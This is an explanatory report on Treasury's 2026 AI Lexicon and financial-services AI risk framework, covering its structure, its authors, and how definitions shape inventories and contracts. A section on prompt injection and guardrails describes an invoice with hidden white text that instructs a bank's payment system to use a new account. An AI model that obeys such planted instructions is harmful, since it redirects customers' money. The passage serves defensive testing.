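# The US Treasury's AI Lexicon and Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

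## What Treasury released in February 2026

On 19 February 2026, the US Department of the Treasury released two documents on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance, the AI Lexicon (the Lexicon) and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF, or the Framework). The Lexicon is a glossary. The Framework is a set of tools that banks, insurers and investment firms can use to identify their AI risks, decide what to do about them and keep proof that they did so.

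On Wednesday 18 February, Treasury announced in a press release, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* (2026), that the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG), a joint project of regulators and financial firms, had finished its work. Six resources would come out during the month. Treasury released the first two on Thursday, with a second press release, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*.

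### The two documents and their purpose

Treasury and its industry partners compiled the Lexicon from academic publications, government resources and existing standards, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. It is meant to help lawyers, engineers, risk managers and heads of business lines at a financial institution discuss AI with each other, and with regulators and technology suppliers. The ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) points out that the Lexicon can also be used in contract negotiations. For example, a bank and a software vendor can agree on one definition before any dispute over what the vendor promised.

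The Framework is for financial institutions of any size and the companies that supply them with AI. It centers on 230 control objectives, each a statement of what an institution should achieve to reduce a risk. The law firm ZwillGen notes in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that neither the Framework nor the Lexicon is binding, but the firm expects both to come up in examinations and contract talks.

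Treasury said it did the work because financial institutions were relying increasingly on AI, but "inconsistent terminology and uneven risk management practices" had made it hard to govern and oversee. It gave no figures and no examples of losses or disputes caused by unclear terms, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. Inconsistent terms could cause trouble if, for example, a bank's fraud team counts an old rule-based filter as AI and its risk department does not. The bank would then start its risk assessment with an inaccurate list of its AI systems.

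There is a little more evidence that practices are uneven. Many organizations believe they already follow the general AI principles of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), which cites an earlier Treasury report on AI in finance. The paper says gaps appear when they apply those principles to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. KPMG has an interest in the Framework, since its staff contributed to it and the firm sells help implementing it.

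Treasury was open about wanting banks to use more AI. It said that the documents would support "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI in the financial sector", and its chief AI officer, Paras Malik, said that they would help institutions "move faster with AI by reducing uncertainty". The reasoning seems to be that a bank without an agreed idea of good practice either waits or debates every project from scratch. A day earlier, Treasury had stressed practical implementation "rather than prescriptive requirements" and said that it most hoped to help small and mid-sized institutions. It did not discuss how an institution should choose between speed and care when they conflict, such as when a test the bank needs would delay a launch by three months.

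Both press releases present the work as support for the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy of the plan in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, argues that the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organizations, and no longer necessarily the supply of models and tools. It attributes slow adoption partly to distrust of AI, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and limiting its risks. Treasury's documents are meant to supply such standards for finance. They serve the plan's purpose more than they carry out an instruction in it, because where the plan called for national AI standards in particular sectors, it put NIST in charge and gave healthcare, energy and agriculture as examples, not finance.

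### Risk, control objective, control and evidence

A risk framework sets out what an organization should decide, do and write down so that it handles its risks consistently, whoever is in charge. It is neither software nor law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

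In a hypothetical example, a bank's website chatbot answers 10,000 customer questions about fees a month. It gets one answer in a hundred wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer $30 on average. The expected harm is then 10,000 × 0.01 × $30, or $3,000 a month.

The *risk* is that the chatbot quotes the wrong fee and customers lose money by relying on it. The *control objective* is what the bank should achieve to reduce that risk, in this case that customers who ask the chatbot about a fee get the correct one. A *control* is a specific action or procedure the bank uses to meet that objective. For example, whenever the price list changes, an employee asks the updated chatbot 200 test questions and keeps it offline until every answer is correct. *Evidence* is a record showing that the control exists and works, such as a dated test report with the questions, the answers and the employee's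 name.

A bank can have one of these four without the next. A bank that writes "our chatbot gives correct fees" into its policy has only an objective. If the employee runs the tests but saves no report, the bank has a control that no auditor can check. A report on last year's price list is evidence of a control that has since lapsed. Banks can also meet the same objective with different controls. A smaller bank with nobody to run 200 tests could set up its chatbot to link to the price list and never state a fee.

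Controls rarely eliminate a risk. If testing cuts the chatbot's errors to one in a thousand, the bank still faces $300 a month of expected harm, which risk managers call the residual risk. The bank must then decide whether that is acceptable given its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals.

### The NIST framework underneath

The Framework adapts the more general AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which NIST released on 26 January 2023. Congress called for the NIST AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST drafted it over several rounds of workshops and public comment. Its use is voluntary in every industry.

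NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These functions contain 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short description of a result that an organization should reach.

| Function | What an organization does | In the case of the fee chatbot | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
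| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and keeps an inventory of its AI systems | The bank names an executive who answers for the chatbot and enters it in the inventory | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm | Staff write down that customers will act on what the chatbot tells them about fees | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system before launch and keeps checking it in use | Staff count wrong answers, first in tests and then in real conversations | 4 | 22 |
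| Manage | Ranks the risks, decides how to treat each of them and prepares for incidents | The bank corrects the errors, or switches the chatbot off | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies throughout the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage. Once its policies and roles are in place, most organizations would move on to Map, which should give them enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with building or buying the system. They then measure and manage, returning to earlier steps as the system or its surroundings change. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. An organization may use only some of the categories and subcategories.

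This effort is meant to produce a trustworthy system, which NIST defines by seven characteristics. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its job and keeps doing it; safe; secure and resilient, meaning that it withstands attacks and recovers from failures; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful biases controlled. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. The characteristics can conflict. For example, a chatbot with access to a customer's whole account history may quote that customer's fees more accurately, but this access reduces the customer's privacy. NIST leaves such conflicts for managers to decide, using evidence from measurement.

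This text doesn't give a bank enough detail to apply it directly. Subcategory Measure 2.11, for example, calls for an organization to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A lender that uses AI to score loan applications would not learn from this which groups of applicants to compare, what measure to use, how large a difference is too large, or how often to repeat the evaluation. NIST left these questions open on purpose. It wrote for hospitals and car makers as much as for banks, does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and refers organizations to the existing rules in their own sector. American Banker describes the federal guidelines as generic and abstract enough for any sector, which reflects NIST's assignment more than a failure to carry it out.

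NIST had set out to address the same complaint. *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a slide deck by NIST staff, says that earlier sets of AI principles "remained too high-level for implementers". The NIST AI RMF was meant to turn those principles into concrete targets and actions. Three years later, the financial industry wanted the framework itself made more concrete.

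NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* provides for "profiles", which are versions of its functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting. According to its page about the framework, NIST published a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in July 2024 and a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The Treasury project similarly adapts the framework for finance. It keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds a layer of control objectives beneath them. The industry council behind the project called the result "an operationalization" of NIST's text.

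Under subcategory Govern 1.1, NIST wants an organization to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that involve AI. The Framework's first control objective there, which KPMG reproduces, is more concrete because it calls for ongoing monitoring and updating. The organization is to identify and monitor the laws, contracts and sector requirements that apply, build them into its AI policies and procedures, and verify that it still complies as they change. This objective would fit a hospital as well as a bank, so here, at least, any detail specific to banking has to come from the accompanying guidance and examples.

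The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST states that a revised version is in progress. The Govern 3 category opens with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so it will probably be rewritten or removed. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training AI models, may also be affected. Because the Framework borrows NIST's structure and numbering, it will then have to either follow the revision or keep categories that NIST has dropped.

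Terminology may also confuse readers who look up the framework today. Since an executive order in autumn 2026, some federal documents have used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, without implying any ability beyond the human level. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, created in 2017 and last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

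### The four components of the Framework

The Framework consists of four components, which Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) and KPMG both list in the same way:

- The **AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire** is a self-assessment by which an institution finds out which of four stages of AI use it has reached: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded.
- The **Risk and Control Matrix** (the matrix) is a large table that links risks to control objectives and shows the stages at which each objective applies.
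- The **Guidebook** is the user manual, with instructions for filling in the questionnaire, reading the matrix and fitting both into the risk management that the institution already has.
- The **Control Objective Reference Guide** goes through the control objectives one by one and gives examples of controls and evidence for each.

An institution uses them in roughly that order. Its questionnaire answers determine its stage, and the stage determines which rows of the matrix apply, so a firm that uses hardly any AI does not start with all 230 objectives. For each objective that remains, the Guidebook helps staff carry it out and the Reference Guide describes the kind of evidence an assessor would expect, as FTI Consulting explains in *Banking's AI Rulebook*. The bank with the fee chatbot would therefore first assess how extensively it uses AI, and would get to its test questions and test reports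 last.

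## Who wrote the documents, and the four planned to follow

The two documents of February 2026 originated in complaints that banks made to Treasury in late 2023. An executive order by President Biden had given the department 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. Treasury held 42 interviews with banks, trade associations, technology companies and consultants, and published *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* in March 2024.

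### The gaps Treasury found in 2024

The people Treasury interviewed did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. One firm avoided the term and called its systems "augmented intelligence" to make clear that their users still made the decisions. Others were frustrated that vendors' descriptions of their products did not always match the banks' understanding of how the products worked. All of them wanted a common lexicon. Treasury added a short glossary to the report as a first attempt and planned a fuller one with regulators and the industry.

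Many institutions had drawn on the NIST AI RMF to write their own AI frameworks, and some had started before NIST published it. Treasury thought NIST's text could use more substance on governance, particularly for finance, and planned to help NIST set up a working group to work toward a version for the financial sector.

In June 2024 Treasury asked the public a broader set of questions about AI in finance and received 103 letters from financial firms, technology companies, consumer groups and others. Jensen and Laxton (2024) summarized them for the department that December in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. These respondents wanted common definitions too, but some thought Treasury's own working definition was so broad that it would bring ordinary statistical models under AI governance. Respondents also did not know what they would gain from following the NIST AI RMF, because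 financial regulators had not made clear whether following it would meet their expectations, or whether regulators used it at all. They therefore supported having NIST and Treasury jointly write a risk profile for finance.

Respondents also worried about suppliers, because small firms buy their AI from a few large companies, may not get the information they need to judge it, and often lack the bargaining power to change the contract. Some doubted that small firms could manage this risk on their own. Others complained that banks and nonbank lenders are supervised differently for the same activity.

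KPMG cites the December report for its claim about gaps with large language models, but Jensen and Laxton do not report any such gaps. The closest statement is in the March report, where some institutions told Treasury that existing risk management frameworks "may not be adequate" for generative AI. This is a weaker claim, since Treasury does not say how many institutions held this view and they were talking about risk frameworks in general. KPMG's claim may still be true, but the 2024 reports are weak evidence for it.

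### From the cloud project to the AIEOG

Treasury's earlier work on cloud computing gave it a model for dealing with a list of gaps. In February 2023 it published a report on banks' use of cloud computing, and that May it launched the Cloud Executive Steering Group, chaired by financial sector leaders. In July 2024, 17 months after the report, Treasury and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) published a set of documents on secure cloud adoption. The AI project followed the same steps and took 23 months to produce its first two documents.

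By December 2024, according to Jensen and Laxton, Treasury was working with the FSSCC and its government counterpart to establish an "AI Executive Steering Group" to address the issues in the March report. This was almost certainly the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG), since the names differ by one word and the partners and task are the same. The work began under the previous administration, although Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) traces the AIEOG to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan probably changed the work's emphasis more than its contents. Treasury's 2024 reports focus on risks and gaps, while its 2026 press releases put much more weight on faster adoption.

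The AIEOG had workstreams on governance, data practices, transparency, fraud and digital identity. Senior executives, including William Demchak, the chief executive of the bank PNC, sat on the group itself.

### Regulators, firms and the Cyber Risk Institute

The government half of the AIEOG was the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), which has existed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its job is to help regulators coordinate and to make the financial system's infrastructure more resilient. Its members are 18 federal and state regulatory organizations, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Luke Pettit, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, chairs the committee.

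The FSSCC, a non-profit founded in 2002, represented the industry. It has more than 70 members, according to American Banker. They include JPMorganChase, Mastercard, the American Council of Life Insurers and the Options Clearing Corporation. Deborah Guild of PNC chairs the council, and her deputy is from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks.

The Framework has a third co-author, the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), which also published it. The CRI, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, was an obvious choice because it had already adapted NIST's separate cybersecurity framework to finance. That adaptation, the CRI Profile, condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations into a shorter set. Nearly 50 financial institutions use it, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. Choosing the CRI meant that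 the sector's version of the NIST AI RMF came out under an industry coalition's name, whereas Treasury's plan in March 2024 had been for a working group at NIST.

Sources differ on how many organizations took part. KPMG's paper on the Framework refers to "more than 100 financial entities", from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, investment firms, insurers and trade associations. KPMG's web page, *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF*, also includes expert advisors and tool providers among the hundred or so participants. Persistent's *The AI Governance Debt* puts the number at 108 financial institutions. If KPMG's web page is right, the number of banks, insurers and investment firms may well have been below 100. None of these figures distinguishes institutions that drafted text from those that only commented on it.

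KPMG calls itself "a key contributor and author". It also mentions "expert advisors" in the plural, which suggests that other consultancies helped, but no other has a confirmed role. KPMG credits NIST and other US and foreign agencies with a "pivotal role" but does not say what they did. Treasury credits the Lexicon to the AIEOG as a whole and names no individual authors.

### The other four resources

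The FSSCC released the last four resources after Treasury's February deadline. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) reported their release on 26 March. American Banker had also expected a resource on operational resilience, based on the early announcements, but none of the four is about that.

All six correspond to gaps in Treasury's report of March 2024:

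| Gap in the March 2024 report | Resource of 2026 | Named authors or leaders |
|---|---|---|
| No common vocabulary | AI Lexicon | AIEOG |
| Too little on governance for finance in the NIST AI RMF | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | CRI, with the FSSCC and FBIIC |
| Weak methods of checking identity online | *Mitigating AI-Powered Attacks Against Identity and Authentication*, with a companion paper for policymakers | American Bankers Association (ABA) and Better Identity Coalition |
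| AI systems whose output nobody can explain | *AI and Explainability in Finance* | None |
| Unclear origin and quality of data | Data Nutrition Labeling | FSSCC workstream and PNC |
| Too little fraud data at smaller institutions | AI Enhanced Fraud | ABA, as co-author |

The identity papers deal with criminals who use generative AI to impersonate people. In one case, a finance executive in Hong Kong sent $25 million to criminals who had used deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) to pose as his colleagues. The first paper groups ten tactics under three main routes of attack and lists tools to counter them. It also has a maturity model, which sets out steps a bank can take at each level of sophistication, since small banks cannot afford everything large ones can. More than 130 experts contributed over 18 months, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership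 to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. The work would therefore have begun around autumn 2024, well before the AI Action Plan.

The companion paper recommends 20 actions to policymakers and regulators. Banks must follow detailed rules when they verify a new customer or let an existing one sign in, and they hesitate to adopt newer tools, such as mobile driver's licenses and passkeys, until regulators confirm that the rules allow them. A passkey replaces a password with a secret key on the customer's device. Banks also depend on government for credentials, because only public authorities issue authoritative identity documents in the United States, and few have a digital counterpart.

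*AI and Explainability in Finance* focuses on generative AI. Explainability matters most when a firm owes someone an explanation, such as when the law requires a lender to give reasons for turning down an applicant. In 2024, banks reported that they lacked a framework for testing and auditing systems whose inner workings they could not inspect. The paper suggests steps toward trustworthy and transparent output and calls for more collaboration with regulators and suppliers. ABA Banking Journal's summary mentions no testing method, so banks may still lack one.

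Data Nutrition Labeling takes its name from the labels on food. In 2024, financial institutions wanted generative AI vendors to state in a standard form what data they had trained a model on, where it came from, and what would happen to data that a customer entered. The 2026 resource recommends a structured way to evaluate the quality of data used in AI, and comes with a video that staff can use to win support for the idea within their institution. A label's usefulness depends on what the supplier is willing to disclose, however, and some of Jensen and Laxton's respondents expected developers to withhold proprietary data.

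The fraud resource describes how criminals use AI, what education programs should contain, and how to respond to incidents such as deepfakes. It also covers technical controls and joint efforts in the sector. Its advice on deepfakes is useful to small banks, but it doesn't give them the fraud data they lack, a problem Treasury had also identified. One large firm told Treasury in 2023 that it had cut fraud by an estimated 50% with models trained on its own records. A small bank has too few records to do the same, and there was no clearinghouse through which banks of all sizes could share theirs. The ABA had separately begun work on an exchange for fraud information.

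### Did the industry write its own standard?

The regulated industry took part at every stage. Private-sector members of the cloud steering group and several FSSCC committees helped Treasury with its interviews for the March 2024 report, and Treasury attached the FSSCC's own paper on AI as an annex. The FSSCC then became half of the AIEOG, and a coalition of financial institutions published the Framework. One bank, PNC, provided the FSSCC's chair, an executive member of the AIEOG and a co-author of the data labels. A bank that helps write a standard has a reason to favor controls it already has and to leave out those that would cost it most.

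Finance Watch, a public-interest group, has urged the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to go beyond sound industry practices and work with national authorities on regulatory and supervisory standards, which legislators would then write into law. Its argument was general and did not address the AIEOG, but it applies at least as strongly to documents that the industry helped write and that no firm has to follow.

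Consumer and civil rights groups also seem to have been absent. Respondents in 2024 had urged Treasury to include consumer advocates, civil rights groups and academics in such partnerships, but neither Treasury nor KPMG mentions a consumer or civil rights group among the participants. Treasury lists financial executives, federal and state regulators and "other key stakeholders", and KPMG adds trade associations, advisors and tool providers.

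This may have affected the choice of subjects. The six resources follow the gaps identified in the March 2024 report, which left consumer protection outside its scope. The December report included consumer protection, and one of its respondents described a harm that a consumer group might have raised. The respondent said banks were using imprecise AI models to detect suspicious activity and were wrongly closing more accounts as a result, with no process for appeal and no deadline for returning frozen money. None of the four later resources is about this problem. The Framework does address consumer concerns by including fairness and privacy, which it takes from NIST's list of characteristics.

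The identity papers help show the industry's influence on policy. Treasury later told Congress in a report that it would issue guidance on using digital credentials to check new customers. The Better Identity Coalition, which co-chaired the identity workstream, had made such guidance a top priority, and its members include financial institutions that were "eager" for it. Treasury was already following digital identity closely in March 2024, so the overlap doesn't show that the industry dictated the policy. Customers would also benefit if deepfakes stopped working. But firms in the AIEOG were clearly making requests of the government as well as accepting its advice.

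The main defense of the arrangement is that the contributors have practical knowledge. Banks had been writing AI frameworks before NIST finished its own, and people who run fraud models every day know which controls work. Demchak and Josh Magri, the CRI's chief executive, both stress that the results suit institutions of any size, which would be hard to achieve without contributions from small banks and credit unions.

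Regulators were also present, and members of the FBIIC joined the identity workstream. Their involvement is some protection against a standard that suits only the banks, though Treasury did not say in its announcements which regulators reviewed which text or what they changed.

Treasury also argues that it deliberately chose practical tools over prescriptive requirements. A voluntary standard that turns out too lenient does less damage than a lenient law, because it doesn't replace any existing duty and supervisors can still ask for more. This argument weakens if examiners start treating the Framework as the measure of good practice.

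On balance, the objection is stronger against the choice of subjects and participants than against the contents. An industry that wanted an easy standard would probably not have started with 230 control objectives, although a long list of objectives can still be easy to meet.

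## The AI Lexicon: what it defines and what its definitions can do

A bank can make a control objective easier to meet by reading its terms narrowly. For example, if an objective applies to all of a bank's AI systems but the bank counts only chatbots as AI, it won't apply the objective to the model it uses to reject loan applicants. Shared definitions can prevent this only if they set sensible boundaries and people agree to use them.

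### Sources and legal force

The US Treasury says the Lexicon covers AI concepts, capabilities and categories of risk. It gathers terms that risk managers and engineers already recognize, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*, and relates them to the use of AI in finance. This saves work for a bank that already uses NIST's vocabulary. But existing sources disagree on definitions. Congress, NIST and the European Union all define AI differently, for example, and choosing one definition for a glossary doesn't stop the others from applying.

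The Lexicon also has competitors. Seven weeks after it came out, AICPA & CIMA, two associated accounting bodies, published their *Glossary of AI Terms* (2026) for accountants and finance staff. They acknowledge that definitions vary and use the glossary as the reference for all of the AICPA's material on AI. A bank's risk department and its accountants could therefore work from different glossaries.

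The Lexicon is optional, and ZwillGen reports that it does not control what a term means in law or in a private contract. A bank does not commit a violation just by defining "AI agent" differently from the Lexicon.

The Lexicon draws on sources like federal law and NIST's publications, which show how much can depend on a definition. Its own entries may be worded differently.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

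The definition of "artificial intelligence" has the widest effect, because it determines which systems go into a bank's inventory. Congress's version, in the US Code's *Definitions* at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the second sentence of the definition, such systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to produce options for information or action.

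NIST's definition in the NIST AI RMF is similar but looser. It drops the description of how a system works and no longer requires humans to set the objectives. It also treats predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of what a system can produce. The two definitions can give different answers for ordinary bank software:

| System | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks card payments above $5,000 from a new country, using a rule an employee wrote | Doubtful, since it makes decisions but builds no model from data | Covered, if read literally |
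| A credit score calculated from past customers' repayments | Covered | Covered |
| A chatbot that drafts replies to customers | Probably covered, though Congress did not list text as an output | Covered |

The European Union's AI Act uses a third definition, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the payment filter would not count as AI at the bank's European branch.

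If a bank has 40 automated systems, of which 25 follow fixed rules, 12 are statistical models and 3 generate text, its AI inventory could have 3, 15 or 40 entries, depending on the definition of AI. Each entry needs an owner, tests and records, so the widest definition could require about 13 times as many sets of tests and records as the narrowest.

But the narrowest definition is worse, because it leaves out the systems that decide who gets a loan. A broad definition seems safer for the inventory, as long as the bank then ranks its systems by the harm they could do. Otherwise its staff would spend as much time on a spam filter as on a lending model.

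### AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as starting a payment, rather than only producing text or a score. It is less clear whether a system is still an agent if a person must approve its actions.

Suppose a system prepares supplier payments and an employee clicks "approve" on each one. If an agent is defined as a system that acts without approval, this system is not an agent, and the bank could avoid any rules for agents by adding an approval button. That would be a poor result if the employee approves 400 payments a day and reads almost none of them. But if an agent is any system that can use other software, the definition also covers a chatbot that only looks up a balance. A bank could avoid both problems by asking what the system can technically do and what would happen if the human check failed.

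The definition also shouldn't depend on how advanced the system is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, makes this point in its November 2026 framework for examiners. A simple program with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. For national banks, the label also affects which guidance applies. The OCC applies its model risk guidance to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and it wrote the newer framework mainly for generative and agentic systems.

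### Hallucination and confabulation

People commonly say that a language model "hallucinates" when it states something false as if it were true. NIST calls this "confabulation" in its profile for generative AI, and also uses the term for answers that depart from the user's question or contradict what the system said earlier. Some commenters on NIST's draft disliked "hallucination" because it attributes a human experience to software.

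The fee chatbot from the earlier example could give a wrong answer in at least three ways:

- It quotes a $12 fee that has never been on any price list.
- It correctly quotes last year's price list, which the bank forgot to replace.
- It misreads the question and quotes the current fee for a different type of account.

Only the first answer is a hallucination under every common definition. If the word means any false answer, all three count. If it means a statement unsupported by the documents the system was given, only the first counts. That definition also covers a fee that the chatbot made up but happened to get right, which a test of accuracy alone would miss.

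The bank needs to know which kind of error it has, because the remedies differ. An invented fee may call for a different model or tighter limits on the model's answers, but an outdated price list is the bank's own mistake, and a better model would still repeat the old prices.

The CRI has since proposed to separate "confabulation" from "hallucination", which NIST treats as two names for the same problem. Separate terms could help if each corresponded to a different cause and a bank's staff could identify the cause from its chatbot's records. If they can't, the bank would have two labels for the same errors, and its error counts would no longer be comparable with those of a bank that follows NIST.

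### Prompt injection and guardrails

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its operator's. NIST distinguishes between direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect injection, where the attacker hides them in material the system will retrieve later. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice with white text on a white background instructing the bank's payment system to use a new account number.

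If a bank's definition covers only the direct form, its testers might type 200 hostile messages into the chat window but never upload an invoice. They could then pass the system as safe without trying the attack that threatens it most. A definition that ignores intent is too broad. It could count a customer's message "forget what I just said" as an attack and send the security team to investigate an ordinary instruction.

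"Guardrails" are the limits that keep an AI system within its intended use. The word is popular with suppliers, partly because it can describe measures of very different strength. One supplier might write "never approve a refund above $500" in the model's instructions. Another might program the refund software to reject any amount above $500, regardless of the model's output. A successful prompt injection could defeat the first limit but not the second, unless the attacker also broke into the refund software.

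A broad definition of guardrails includes both. A narrow one might cover only filters on what the model reads and writes, which would leave out the limit in the refund software, the more reliable of the two. No definition of "guardrails" solves this problem, so when a supplier promises them, the bank should have the supplier name each mechanism and state who can turn it off.

### Explainability and third-party AI risk

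NIST uses "explainability" for an account of how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means given the system's purpose. Many people use the two terms interchangeably. A lender that has to give a rejected applicant its reasons needs a more specific explanation than either term describes.

If explainability requires only a general description of the model, a lender could call its system explainable after writing that it "weighs income, debts and payment history". The applicant would still not know that two late payments in March led to the rejection. If explainability requires the actual reasons for each decision, a simple scoring formula can meet the standard and most language models can't. If a bank asks a language model why it rejected an application, the model will generate a fluent answer that may not reflect what produced the decision. A bank that relied on that answer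 could send applicants false reasons.

The main choice in defining "third-party AI risk" is how far along the chain of suppliers to look. The narrowest definition covers AI products that the bank knowingly buys. It would miss a payroll company that adds an AI assistant to its software in a routine update, or an outside law firm that puts the bank's documents into a chatbot. It would also miss the company that built the underlying model, with which the bank may have no contract. A wider definition includes all three, but a small bank with 150 suppliers would then have to ask each one about AI and keep asking as their products change. The bank could reasonably start with the suppliers that hold customer data or can move money.

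### A contract between a bank and an AI supplier

Such differences can cost money once a contract depends on them. Suppose the bank rents its fee chatbot from a supplier for $20,000 a month. Under the contract, the supplier must cover any loss that a hallucination causes a customer, and must refund a tenth of the fee if more than 0.5% of answers in a month are hallucinations. The contract does not define "hallucination".

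As in the earlier example, 100 of the chatbot's 10,000 answers in a month are wrong, and each costs a customer $30. The chatbot invents the fee in 30, uses the bank's outdated price list in 60, and misreads the question in 10.

| Meaning of "hallucination" | Number | Rate | Refund of the fee | Customers' losses covered | Supplier pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any false answer | 100 | 1.0% | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
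| A statement with no support in the bank's documents | 30 | 0.3% | $0 | $900 | $900 |

The bank will argue for the first meaning and the supplier for the second, and neither is absurd. The first makes the supplier pay for errors caused by a price list that the bank failed to update, so a careful supplier would refuse it or charge more. The second leaves the bank with the cost of the misread questions, errors that the model probably caused. The parties would do better to divide responsibility for errors by cause when they sign the contract, and to agree on who checks the answers and how many they check.

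"Incident" raises a similar problem over reporting. Suppose the supplier must report every incident within 24 hours. On a Monday it updates the model, and the chatbot starts to quote three times as many wrong fees, though nobody has attacked the chatbot and it has not gone offline. If "incident" means a security breach or an outage, the supplier has nothing to report, and the bank may first hear of the problem from angry customers. If the term also covers harmful output or a sharp drop in accuracy, the bank should know by Tuesday and can switch the chatbot off.

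The Lexicon would help here if the parties used it in the negotiation. A small bank that cannot afford to draft its own definitions could propose the Lexicon's, which regulators and large firms helped to produce. The supplier might object that banks wrote much of it, but the two sides would at least start from the same definitions.

Without such an agreement, the Lexicon has much less influence. A court deciding what "hallucination" meant would normally look at the contract, the parties' dealings and the usual meaning in their trade. The bank could offer the Lexicon as evidence of that usual meaning, and the supplier would reply that the Lexicon says it does not govern private contracts. The bank might still win, but one sentence in the contract could have made the argument unnecessary.

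That sentence would either copy the definition or cite the February 2026 edition by date. The definition would then bind both sides because they agreed to it, whatever the Lexicon says about its own legal force. Including the date prevents a later edition from changing the supplier's obligations.

However, a contract with a supplier cannot change the bank's duties to anyone else. Customers who relied on a wrong fee can still complain to the bank, whatever the supplier has to refund. Under a rule that federal bank regulators adopted in 2021, a bank must also notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer-security incident has occurred. The rule defines these incidents, so one must be reported even if the bank and its supplier have agreed to call it a "service issue."

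### Executive Order 14434 and "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, seven months after the Lexicon came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires executive departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (AI) in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents.

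Agencies must do this only as far as the law permits. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other earlier documents keep their wording unless they are amended separately. The Lexicon and the Framework can therefore stay as they are. The order is also addressed to the executive branch, so it does not bind the CRI, any bank, or the industry council behind the Lexicon.

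The order defines SI by reference to the technologies that count as AI under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). A system that counted as AI in February, such as the fee chatbot or a simple credit-scoring system, therefore counts as SI in a federal document today. It is still unclear whether the payment filter with its handwritten rule qualifies.

The White House argued that "artificial" undersold the technology by implying that AI tools merely copy human thinking, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The computer scientist John McCarthy had introduced "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. Trump suggested the new name at the United Nations and signed the order about a week later. In between, he polled his social media followers on whether to use "super" or "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000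 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

The new term already had another meaning. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A bank that states "we do not use super intelligence" could be correct in the developers' sense and wrong in the government's. The order uses two capitalized words and the industry usually writes one, but this difference helps little because the two forms sound the same in speech.

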